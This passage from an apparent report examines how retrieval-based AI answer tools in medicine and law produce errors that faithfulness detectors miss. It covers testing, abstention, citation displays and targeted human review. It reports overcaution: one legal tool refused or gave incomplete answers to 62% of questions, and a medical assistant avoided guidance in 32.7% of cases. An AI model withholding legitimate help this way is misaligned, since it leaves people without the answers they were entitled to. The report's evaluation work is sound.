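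One pair of questions shows how a faithful answer can fail. Both describe the same pregnant patient, but the first uses the phrase "severe nausea" and the second uses the clinical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". For the first, the search found a passage on treatment, and the answer named suitable drugs and tests. For the second, it found a definition from the same source, a study exercise for students, and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one. The second answer was just as vague, but because it was faithful to the retrieved passages, a faithfulness detector would probably not have flagged it.

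### What operators can do, and what it costs

An operator can write questions about its own documents, record the right answers and count the wrong answers that the detector passes. The test should include passages with competing details, such as two dates for one bridge or two fees on one price list, because a test made only of invented details can't measure b. It also has to be fairly large. If a tester checks n passed answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so 300 answers without an error are consistent with an error rate of about 1%.

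Most of the cost of testing is expert time. Masimov and colleagues spent $51.82 on model use for their whole project, but a doctor had to approve all 160 questions, and the team examined 606 rejected claims by hand. The test must also be repeated when the product changes. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's responses changing during their study.

Abstention, or declining to answer when the evidence looks weak, helps only if the system declines mainly the questions it would get wrong. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, meaning refusals or answers without citations, to 62% of the legal questions, and nearly half of its other responses were hallucinations. In Chauhan's *PageRecall*, withholding unsupported answers would have cut multiple-choice accuracy from 90% to 54%.

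Ren's results show the trade-off in a medical setting. With its original instructions, the assistant avoided giving guidance on 32.7% of the Kenyan cases, often by telling the user to see a doctor. New instructions cut this to 3.2% and doubled the share of important facts conveyed, from 14% to 28%, but the share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. The new instructions may still be better for a nurse with no doctor nearby.

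Ren also looked for a signal that takes little compute and shows when the system should ignore its search results. The similarity between question and passage was not good enough. Only 41% of the passages that passed the strictest cut-off were specific enough to be useful, and that cut-off discarded more than three-quarters of the useful passages. In a separate test with another model, the similarity score was no help in predicting whether retrieval would improve an answer. Ren suggests using the model's confidence in its answer instead, but that would still miss a wrong detail that the model repeats every time.

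Few people in the citation experiment even hovered over a link, so the system should show the source sentence next to the question without requiring a click. For the Tarn Bridge error, the screen could show the sentence about trains directly below the question about cars.

When an answer draws on several source sentences, the display needs to quote all of them, with their dates and full names, or it will hide the same relations that the answer lost. These quotations take up space and reading time, and the operator has to find the right source sentences. They could also backfire, because if random links can raise trust, a quotation that readers only glance at might too. Operators should therefore test whether the display helps people find errors, not just whether they like it.

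A person who reads the question, the answer and the source can catch errors that automated checks miss. Magesh and colleagues note that lawyers have a professional duty to check the tool's answers, but checking every statement by hand uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Longer answers add to the work because they contain more statements to verify. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

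Review takes less work if reviewers concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong. In the cardiology study, a second model re-examined 300 claims that the checker had accepted and disagreed with 11. The doctor found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 chosen at random from the rest. At those rates, the 300 claims would contain nine or ten errors, and reviewing only the 11 disputed claims, under 4% of the total, would find about a third of them. The samples are small, and most of the estimated errors are among claims that both models accepted.

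A program that compares numbers and the wording of recommendations could also help. Masimov and colleagues estimate it would have caught four of the doctor's five errors. It would still miss many numbers taken from the wrong part of a passage. Where a wrong dose or a misread ruling could do serious harm, someone qualified still has to read the source with the question in mind.
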